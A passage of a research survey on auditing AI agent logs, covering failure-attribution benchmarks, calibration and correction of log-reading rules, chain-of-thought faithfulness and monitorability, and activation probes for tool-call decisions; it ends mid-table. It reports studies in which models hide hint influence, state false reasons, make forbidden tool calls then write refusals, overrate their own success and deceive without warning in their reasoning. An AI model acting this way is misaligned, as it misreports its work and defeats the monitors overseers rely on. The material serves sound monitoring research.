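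Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored 18% for identifying both the type and location of errors in web research traces, and 5% in coding traces. Gemini's F1 score was 0.70 for detecting when agents strayed from their goal, but almost every model scored zero for detecting when agents lost track of their context. A log reader's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it assigns any one label. All eight models are now more than a year old.

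### The responsible agent and the decisive step

Who&When covers failed attempts at real-world questions, many of which require browsing the web. Zhang and colleagues define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If τ is the original run, Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the run with agent i's action at step t replaced by a correct one, the mistake is decisive when

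Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

The definition describes an experiment in which someone corrects one action and lets the rest of the run follow from it. The annotators instead assigned the labels by reading the logs and judging what would have happened. Correcting the suspected step and rerunning from there could test their judgments.

This took the three experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They discussed every label that one of them was unsure about until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. The final data set therefore has one answer per log, even where the experts first disagreed. If a model names a different step in one of those logs, that answer may also be reasonable.

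The two headline results for 2025 come from different methods, both using GPT-4o. The 53.5% for the agent comes from giving the model the whole log at once. The 14.2% for the step comes from presenting the log one step at a time and stopping when the model reports a mistake. The whole-log method found the decisive step in only about 9% of cases on average, less than the 12% that random guessing would achieve.

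The right agent is easier to name than the right step, partly because a system has only a handful of agents, while a log in this collection can have 130 steps. Someone who names the wrong step can also still name the right agent if that agent acted more than once. Choosing the step is also a harder judgement, since it requires deciding that every earlier mistake was harmless or could have been repaired. A rough location is easier to find. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, which may be enough for a developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway.

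Newer models do much better on both tasks. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave twelve models the logs and asked for the agent and the step. These three had the highest scores:

| Model | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
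| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

In 2025, o1 had the best step accuracy on the hand-built system, at 14%. But the test sets were small. The percentages are consistent with 28 hand-built and 63 generated logs, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. Another sample could easily change the ranking of the three models, but the gap between agent and step accuracy on the hand-built system is too large to be due to chance.

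Programs trained for this task may do better than models given only the log and a question. *StepFinder* (2026) reports a significant improvement over earlier model-based methods on Who&When. On a different benchmark, *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for the agent and 63.3% for the step, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A program can also score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of retail tasks in which always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. In many of these failures, the agent never did something it should have done, and the labels put the decisive step at the point where it gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to a model, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another, still below the last-step rule. They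 attribute most of the model's earlier errors to a different definition of "decisive". Step accuracy is hard to interpret without such a baseline, particularly for trained programs, which can learn where labels usually fall.

### What kappa leaves out

Two readers can have a high kappa and both be wrong, because they are interpreting the same text. Suppose an agent edits a file, runs the tests and writes that it has verified the fix. Two annotators whose guidelines count this as verification will agree every time, but they will both be wrong whenever the tests don't execute the edited line. A language model given the same guidelines will probably make the same mistake, so its kappa with the annotators will be high too.

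Adding a third annotator doesn't help if all three have only the log. To find the mistake, someone needs other evidence, such as a record of which lines the tests executed. When an agent failed to find information on the web, the Who&When annotators sometimes had to visit the sites to see whether it was there. The TRAIL annotators checked nothing outside the trace, because the models they were testing weren't expected to either. That makes the comparison with the models fair, but the reference standard omits errors that the trace doesn't reveal.

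Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a test in which three models received the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions, yet disagreed about the kind of failure. Either some of the models misapplied a definition or the definitions allow more than one answer, and kappa can't distinguish these explanations.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a reader counts too many steps or too few. If one reader misses 40 verification steps and reports 80 false ones, and another misses 80 and reports 40 false ones, their kappas with the annotators can be identical, although the first overcounts verification and the second undercounts it. To correct a count, we need to know the two kinds of error separately.

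### A calibration procedure for agent logs

Fan and colleagues carried out a full calibration against speech with students. MAST, TRAIL and Who&When don't include one, and neither do the studies of coding agents by Liu and colleagues and by Bouzenia and Pradel. I found no published study that applies this calibration to AI agents, but I didn't search specifically for one, so one may exist. An agent's chain of thought may not be faithful, so human annotators who can inspect the files and tests are probably a safer reference for steps such as verification.

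A calibration with such annotators could go as follows:

1. Fix the labels and the unit of counting, including doubtful cases such as rereading an edited file or running an edit and a test in one command. Anyone who changes the definition after seeing the results should test it on new logs.
2. Draw a random sample of runs from the logs of interest, including successful ones. A collection of failures such as Who&When can't show how often a reader finds a decisive mistake in a run that had none.
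3. Have two people label the sampled steps separately, without seeing the log reader's output. If they can see it, they may adopt its mistakes, and the reader will then appear more accurate than it is.
4. Compare the reader's labels with the agreed human labels in a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts each combination of the two.
5. Hold out whole tasks and whole models for the final test. Runs of the same task share file names and commands, and runs of the same model share habits. A rule tuned on some of them may therefore do well on the others and badly elsewhere.
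6. Report the uncertainty. Steps from one run resemble one another, so a thousand steps from ten runs contain far less information than a thousand steps from a thousand runs. One remedy is to recalculate the results many times on random selections of whole runs and report how much they vary.
7. Repeat the calibration after a change of model, harness or tools.

The last item can affect even the list of labels. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three MAST modes (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. If these failures disappear from the counts after a developer switches to such a design, that isn't evidence that the agents are more capable. *Ask Your Advisor* checked MAST labels on the agents it studies and found exact agreement on the main failure mode in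 87.5% of cases. It also warns that several modes can occur only when agents communicate, so comparisons must account for how much communication each system allows.

Here is an invented confusion matrix for a rule that flags verification steps:

| | Annotators: verification | Annotators: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the step | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Rule doesn't flag the step | 40 | 720 | 760 |
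| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The rule's sensitivity is 160/200, or 0.80. Its true-negative rate, the share of other steps that it leaves unflagged, is 720/800, or 0.90. Its positive predictive value in this sample is 160/240, or 0.67.

Calibration takes more labelling when a label is rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five percentage points takes about 246 verification steps, even if they are all independent. If 10% of steps are verification, annotators would have to label about 2,460 steps to find that many. Researchers can reduce this work by oversampling the steps that the rule flags, provided that the annotators don't know which steps were flagged and the analysis weights those steps back to their real share of all steps.

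### Correcting the count

Log readers that often err on single logs can still give useful totals. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on the hand-built system attributed failures to its web-browsing agent most often, as did the annotators. But errors don't necessarily cancel out over many logs. A rule that wrongly flags one in ten non-verification steps as verification will still do so across a million logs.

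If the rates from the calibration still hold, they can be used to correct the total. Let f be the share of steps that the rule flags, π the true share of verification steps, S the sensitivity and T the true-negative rate. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms:

f = Sπ + (1 − T)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the corrected share:

π = (f + T − 1) / (S + T − 1)

The share of flags that are correct is then Sπ / f. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

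Suppose we apply the rule above to the logs of two other agents:

| Steps flagged | Corrected share of verification | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 29% | 76% |
| 15% | (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 7% | 38% |

The first agent verifies its work twice as often as the second according to the raw counts, and four times as often after correction. The rule is equally sensitive for both agents, but the second verifies its work so rarely that most of the flags in its logs are false alarms.

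The correction assumes that S and T are the same in the new logs as in the calibration sample. A new harness can easily change them. If it runs the tests automatically at the start of every session, the rule may flag many test runs that check nothing, which lowers T. If a new model puts its tests inside longer scripts that the rule misses, S falls. The corrected figure would then be wrong, perhaps by more than the raw count. Even with the same model and harness, harder tasks could change both rates.

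Small errors in T matter most when the label is rare. With 800 independent steps, the 95% margin around a true-negative rate of 0.90 is about two percentage points. With that margin alone, the second agent's corrected share could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. Uncertainty in S and similarity between steps in the same run would widen the range.

The formula can give an impossible answer. If the rule flagged 8% of an agent's steps, the corrected share would be −3%. The rule should wrongly flag 10% of steps even in logs with no verification, so either chance has lowered the count or T is higher in these logs than in the sample. Replacing −3% with zero would hide the problem. The formula is also unreliable when S + T is close to 1, because the rule then flags verification and other steps at nearly the same rate.

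The annotators' labels also have to be right. Annotator errors unrelated to the rule's errors will usually make the rule look worse than it is. If the annotators and the rule share an error, the rule will look better than it is, and the correction will reproduce that error. In the example of tests that never execute the edited line, both would count those test runs as verification, and the corrected share would include them all.

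### Testing hypotheses over whole collections

Some systems now search hundreds of traces for patterns that nobody defined beforehand. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Scale AI. A developer asks a question, such as why an agent fails, and a coordinating language model starts other language models called "Scouts" and "Investigators". Scouts read a small sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Each Investigator takes one hypothesis, applies it to every trace, compares groups such as successes and failures, and reports the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report includes only confirmed findings, each with a count and a list of supporting traces.

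This is a clear improvement on reading five failed runs and guessing what they have in common, but the count still comes from a log reader. In a representative finding from the paper, 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python (84%) involved code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. Someone given the list of traces can check that it contains 94, but can't tell from the list alone whether each label is right. The label is also easy to apply in hindsight, because when an answer is wrong and the code ran normally, faulty mathematics is one of the few explanations left. Annotators could label a sample of traces without knowing which answers were wrong, and the developer could then use their labels to correct the 84%. The rates from the invented example can't be right here, because they would give a corrected share of 106%.

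According to the same finding, the agent cross-checked its result in 19 traces and caught the modelling error in none of them. That suggests cross-checking didn't help much, but a check that catches one error in seven would still miss all 19 errors about 5% of the time.

Manglik and colleagues validated Insights Generator in four ways. A language model compared its reports with those of other systems, human experts rated individual findings, experts used the reports to improve an agent, and a coding program used them to do so automatically. In the comparison with other systems, Insights Generator won 76.0% of its pairings on two benchmarks, and the next system won 60.7%. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the model that ran the competing systems, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4 and got similar rankings. They left the coverage measure out of their main results because its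 reference list came from the findings of the systems under test. The rankings show only how the systems compare with one another. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well reports explain mechanisms, give specifics and suggest action, Insights Generator averaged 1.41.

The test with human experts is more convincing. Experts who used these reports to modify an agent's scaffold raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points over the original, compared with 16.2 points for the strongest alternative (p = 0.016). This is good evidence that the reports help people improve agents. It is weaker evidence that any particular count is accurate, because an expert can still find the right part of the code from a report that overstates a fault.

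Testing many hypotheses also creates false discoveries. If Investigators tested 20 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, they would confirm one on average by chance. The Scouts' sample is also part of the collection on which the Investigators test the hypotheses, so a pattern that was unusually common in the sample by chance is more likely to be confirmed, especially if the collection is small. Developers can guard against both problems by testing the confirmed findings again on traces that no Scout or Investigator has read. In the automated experiment, the researchers similarly score the proposed improvements on held-out tasks.

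*TraceSIR* (2026) describes another system that combines diagnoses of single traces into a report. The system first converts each trace into a shorter standard form. The paper lists as a limitation that every stage, from this conversion to the final report, depends on the underlying model. If the conversion drops a failed test, the later stages can't count it. Annotators calibrating such a system therefore need to label the original traces, because labels made from the shortened versions would miss the same test.

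## The agent's stated reasoning set beside its actions

Annotators usually work from the same log as the log readers they check, so both can miss what the log leaves out. Fan and colleagues had a separate source, because their students said what they were thinking while they worked. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its chain of thought, the text that a model generates before a tool call or an answer. Many logs already contain this text, so researchers could calibrate process labels with little extra effort if they could use it as Fan and colleagues used speech.

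### How far the comparison with thinking aloud holds

A chain of thought is concurrent with the agent's actions, and each passage has a place in their sequence. Researchers could code the passages as "locating the fault" or "checking the result", compare the codes with the tool calls and calculate a match rate, as with the students. In some ways the material is easier to work with than speech, because nobody has to transcribe it or remind the model to keep talking.

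However, Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud depends on the speech leaving the work largely undisturbed, whereas a chain of thought is part of the work. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how much changing the reasoning changes the answer. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning telling the model to leave out the most obvious name. Across 50 such requests, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason given.

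Reasoning text can therefore be one of the causes of an action, whereas human speech is assumed not to be. The experiment doesn't show that a model's own reasoning always has this effect, and the model's decision may already be fixed before the reasoning starts.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that agents store their reasoning in memory and reuse it, so an unsupported assumption can steer their actions for many steps. They call such a reasoning step unfaithful because the available evidence doesn't support it. It may still be faithful in the sense used here, since the mistaken assumption did lead to the actions.

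Training also shapes the stated reasoning. According to the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning optimizes the reasoning for its contribution to a highly rewarded final answer, without supervising it directly. This is useful because the reasoning may contain things that training penalizes in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. But a model can be rewarded for a good answer even if its reasoning isn't a complete or accurate account of how it reached that answer.

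Readers often can't see the text of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) collected reasoning from several models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only summaries. GPT-5.4 returned nothing at its default setting and offers at most a summary, so Santano left it out of the results. A summary may omit a doubt that the model expressed in its full reasoning.

### Reasoning, decision and action at a poker table

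Comparing a model's reasoning with its actions means checking both whether its stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two comparisons by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another.

Poker suits this purpose because a program can calculate a reference action for every turn. It needs two numbers. *Equity* is the share of the pot that a hand can expect to win, which Wang's program estimated from 500 random simulations. *Pot odds* are the price of staying in:

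Pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

With 100 chips in the pot and 20 to call, the pot odds are 20/120, or 0.167. The reference rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The rule is a simple benchmark, not an optimal strategy.

In one prompting condition, the model reasoned step by step, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then gave the action in a format the game could execute. Wang used two programs to measure how often the decision and the action disagreed. One read the labelled line, and the other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match.

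| Model | Disagreement, phrase search | Responses it could read | Disagreement, labelled line | Responses it could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search gives rates more than ten times as high because models also mention options they don't take in their reasoning. If a model writes "I should raise, though against a tighter player it would be best to call" and then raises, the search counts this as a contradiction.

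In the step-by-step condition, Flash-Lite made 441 decisions, and the labelled line disagreed with the action in about 8 of them. The phrase search could parse about 335 of the decisions and flagged roughly 74 as disagreements. Even if it found all 8 real disagreements, at least 66 of the flags were false, so its positive predictive value was at most 11%. The comparison is less reliable for Haiku, because the confidence interval for its labelled-line figure implies about 1,900 decisions, but it made only 387 in that condition. The two rates therefore appear to come from different runs.

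Low disagreement between the labelled line and the action is also easy to achieve. The model generates the action shortly after the line, with the line in its input, so it only has to repeat one word.

The larger gap was between reasoning and decision. Wang had Haiku write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four separate lines. It gave 1,928 complete responses, and its overall agreement with the reference action was 62.1%. Wang could classify 653 of the errors:

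- In 37.8%, the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 28.8%, the hand was close to a threshold.
- In 33.4%, or 218 cases, the inputs were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them.

In one of the 218 decisions, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". All but one of the 218 were more cautious than the rule. When Wang instructed the model to apply the rule mechanically, decisions that departed from it fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. They made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's complete responses, compared with 11.3% of Haiku's.

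Wang treats these as conflicts with the agent's own stated rule, but the prompt supplied that rule and told the model to write it down. The remark about marginal strength may be closer to what produced the decision than the rule was. The rule also partly explains the one-sided pattern, because it requires a raise in almost every hand where staying in is free, and a player who should raise can depart from the rule only by being more cautious. Still, the stated decision was a very good predictor of what these agents did next, much better than the premises above it.

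### Checking finished transcripts for consistency

Poker has a reference rule, but most agent logs don't, so Santano asks only whether an answer follows from the reasoning before it. A reader can judge this property, called *consistency*, from the transcript. Testing whether reasoning is faithful usually takes an experiment in which someone changes a suspected cause and sees whether the answer changes. Consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful, because the model may have made it up to fit the answer.

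Santano's scanner, which uses Claude Opus 4.6, sorts inconsistencies into six types, including reasoning that points to a different answer from the one given and reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. On 60 labelled transcripts, many of them altered to contain an inconsistency, the scanner had a precision of 0.96 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.71. It missed all five examples of reasoning that contradicted itself.

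The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of unaltered transcripts from three models, depending on the model and the test. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about stages of AI training, and most of those flags were for thin reasoning. But Gemini's reasoning was available only as a summary, so the summary may have been what was thin. Many of the flags for DeepSeek V4 Pro were for absent reasoning, and in one published example the reasoning field is empty. Such flags may reflect what the log contains more than how the model reached its answer.

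Other flags are harder to explain away. In one transcript, Gemini had to identify which stage of development a piece of text came from. The summary of its reasoning switched from "pretraining" to "evaluation", but its final answer was "pretraining". Either the summary omitted a last change of mind or the answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

### When a hint changes the answer

To show that a model's stated reasoning omits a cause, researchers need to know the cause independently of that reasoning, which they can do by planting it themselves. In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B with the hint, the hint very probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

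*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), the usual starting point for this work, used six kinds of hint. Its main result, as summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), is that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.

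In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in 9,154 trials, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of the trials.

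The evidence is weak for Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. The hint was still in the model's input when Mehta asked the follow-up question, so the model could have found it only then. The question also encourages the model to say yes. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials.

The 20.7% also measures something different from Chen and colleagues' 25%, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for without mentioning a tag that marked a wrong option as verified. The tag hadn't changed the answer, so the reasoning didn't omit a cause. Mehta also detected mentions of hints by matching keywords, including common phrases such as "note that", and didn't check the results against human judgement.

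Even choosing the hinted option doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted wrong option 1,281 times and the other two wrong options 1,075 times in total, an average of about 540 each, so ordinary mistakes could explain a good part of the 1,281.

Young counted only cases in which the model switched from its unhinted answer to the hinted one. Across 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Most of that range is well above the figures from 2025.

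Some of the difference may come from the scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A list of text patterns detected an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, and the patterns combined with a panel of language models detected one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which was asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

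The methods disagreed most about hints that appeal to a person's opinion. The combined method counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%, with a kappa of 0.06. In 883 cases the combined method found an acknowledgement and Claude didn't, while the reverse happened twice. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then reasons its way to B has mentioned the hint without giving it as a reason. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what the researcher wants to know, so a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

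*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

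### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

What a text says may be true even if it omits a cause. The students who glanced at the timer while talking about their essays left something out, but what they said about the essays could still be accurate. If a text states a false cause, though, it leads the reader to infer a process that didn't take place.

Omissions lower the sensitivity of stated reasoning, and false causes lower its positive predictive value. Omissions mainly make a missing mention uninformative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and the model mentions influential hints 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. If the model never mentions hints that had no influence, a missing mention lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or 43%. False causes are worse for a log reader because they make the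 causes the text does state less reliable.

Hao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models give false causes for their actions. They inserted a reason to leave Einstein out of the list, then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned him. The three models disclosed the inserted reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, and in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was mild, such as the use of Einstein's name in propaganda. In the remaining cases, they typically gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

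Comparing lists with and without the insertion identifies the real cause, so these explanations are wrong as well as incomplete. The exact rates are less certain. The paper describes asking the question in all 30,000 altered runs, but DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected name in 26% to 44% of its lists, so in those cases it had no omission to explain. The model also didn't write the reasoning itself, so the rates may differ when it does.

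It is usually harder to establish that a stated cause is false. In Mehta's main experiment, models picked the hinted option without mentioning the hint in 382 trials. Mehta classes the answers to the follow-up question in 317 of these trials as denials. Since nearly every model said it had noticed the hint, the models were probably denying that the hint influenced them. Some of these denials may be true, because many of the hinted choices could have been ordinary mistakes.

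Agents' stated reasons can also follow the role a prompt assigns. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. They classified 13,780 of the reasons agents wrote just before giving in. Agents told to act as children cited impulse or craving in 53.8% of cases, and agents told to act as seniors weighed costs and benefits in 63.8%. Agents cited fatigue in 19.7% of late failures, although nothing in the task could tire a language model. The role may have changed how the agents decided, but the reasons also read like what people would expect a child or a tired person to write. The researchers treat the reasons as self-reports and draw no conclusions about internal causes.

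### Final messages as retrospective reports

An agent's final message is a retrospective report, and after a long run the model may have to generate it without the full record.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often an agent refuses a request in its closing text after attempting it through tool calls. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked for data that the agent's rules placed off limits. In one case, the model used forbidden arguments in calls to the tools that query clinical data and export documents, then wrote that it must follow data protection protocols.

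Their GAP measure counts a run if two things are true:

GAP = the final text refuses and reveals no planted personal data, and at least one tool call was forbidden

The study looked for the refusal in the last message, after all tool calls had ended. It found such cases in all six models over 17,420 runs, including 219 in which the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorized. If all 219 came from the roughly 4,500 runs that combined that prompt with a request meant to break the rules, the rate is about 5%.

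An auditor who read only the closing messages would count these as refusals and be seriously mistaken about their effects, though the tool calls in the log are enough to correct the mistake. Not every such message is a false report. If a model queried patient records and then withheld them, "I can't share patient records" may be true, but "I did not access any patient records" would be false. In a third of the planned runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so a refusal there might accurately report what happened. The measure shows that closing text and tool calls diverge, but a reader has to compare the wording with the log to find out whether the agent misreported its run.

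Agents' reports of success have the same weakness. Dorsch and colleagues' database agent, for example, rated itself too generously. A reader can usually check a claim about actions or effects, such as that the tests passed, against the rest of the log, but nothing there can settle a claim about why the agent ran them.

### What reasoning adds to a log of actions

Hint experiments are a hard test for reasoning text, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any steps. Supporters of reading the text argue that difficult tasks do require written steps, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. When a task takes many dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a reader can follow them too.

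This argument is persuasive for the steps that the model needs to write down. But an agent may need to write out how to repair a program without needing to write anything to decide to skip the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning needed for the answer from reasoning needed to process the property the reader is looking for. It reports cases in which readers couldn't detect that property even though the reasoning was demonstrably necessary for the answer. These failures can't be explained by the model justifying an answer it had already reached.

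*Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes a similar problem with decisions to deceive. In the study, one model read another's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predicted whether the other model would be honest. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons, and a decision to deceive could follow without any earlier sign of it.

An agent's stated reasoning is useful in practice if it helps a reader assess the agent's behaviour. *Monitorability* is the extent to which a reader, usually another language model, can use an agent's outputs to detect some property of its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. Reasoning can omit much of what went on in the model and still reveal a plan to deceive the user.

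OpenAI has compared readers who had different parts of the record. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which reuses the tests, describes three kinds:

- In *intervention* tests, the researchers change the agent's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and ask the reader to infer the corresponding change in reasoning.
- *Process* tests use problems that have a limited set of possible solution paths.
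- In *outcome-property* tests, the researchers know certain properties of the output by design, and the reader looks for evidence that the agent's decisions made use of them.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind it, reports that readers did better still when they had all of the model's outputs. A great advantage of these tests is that the researchers know the right answer independently of the text. However, OpenAI can read its models' reasoning in full, while outside developers often get a summary, so they may not get the same benefit.

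Two other studies also found information in the reasoning that was missing from the final answers. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), readers who saw only the final answers did much worse than readers who saw the reasoning. The models were small and had an unusual design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. In some examples, the reasoning explained how a cue had affected the answer, but the final answer left this out. In Young's keyword counts across 12 models, about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with only 28.6% of final answers. A log that keeps only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

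The text in an agent's log is most useful when it contains something specific that the actions can confirm. If an agent writes "the tests only check the total, so I'll return a fixed number" and its next edit does that, the reader has learned something that the edit alone might not reveal. Readers should conclude very little from the absence of such a sentence. How much to conclude also depends on the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have released most of OpenAI's test data and code for calculating the results, so other researchers can repeat the comparison on new models.

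## Tool-call decisions read from a model's internal activations

An agent's reasoning text is output, so it can omit or misstate what produced a tool call. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Logs don't normally contain activations, but anyone who has the model and the exact text it received can recompute them by running the text through the model again. In principle, researchers could use activations to distinguish two computations that leave identical lines in a log.

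Much of the research on tool use concerns whether a model's next step is a tool call or an ordinary reply. A model's "decision" here means whichever of the two it goes on to produce.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called the activation at that layer and position. Activations also carry information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole request.

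A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from an activation. To build one for tool calls, researchers collect activations x from many runs, record whether the model called a tool in each, and fit a list of weights w so that

p = σ(w · x)

is close to 1 for runs with a call and close to 0 for the others. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change.

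Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with a tool call than to a randomly chosen run without one. Suppose two runs with a call score 0.9 and 0.4, and three runs without one score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of predictions are right. The measure is useful when one outcome is rare, because a classifier that always predicts the common outcome can be highly accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

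A probe only reads activations. To test whether a pattern in them affects what the model does, researchers change the activations during a run, which is called steering. One common method takes the average activation in runs with a tool call, μ₊, and in runs without one, μ₋, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activation h:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. When α is 1, the push is as large as the average difference between the two groups.

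### A decision that shows before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. In When2Call, about 57% of requests need a tool, and the rest need a direct answer, a question to the user, or an admission that the available tools can't help. The other benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with requests that a listed tool can handle and one with requests that none can.

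The researchers let each model reason and act, and recorded whether it called a tool. They trained separate probes to predict that decision at different layers and nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. At the best layer, the AUROC before any reasoning was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, it dropped, and then it rose to nearly 1 by the end.

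The model may still have had the information after the drop, because it can use information from earlier positions without repeating it in the activation at each new token. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at its end in over 80% of cases, and the predictions made at the end matched the actual decisions almost perfectly. In the remaining cases, possibly nearly a fifth, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome.

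Some of the early signal may come from the prompt. When2Call includes requests with an empty list of tools, where anyone could predict from the prompt alone that the model won't call one. In the BFCL set, requests with a suitable tool come from one collection and those without from another, so a probe could do well by telling the collections apart. A classifier trained only on the words of the prompt would show how much such cues contribute, but the paper doesn't report one. Choosing the best of several layers can also make the result look somewhat better than it would on new data.

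### Steering the decision, and the reasoning that follows

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector from activations just before the reasoning and applied it to 100 new examples in each condition. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model | Benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
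|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
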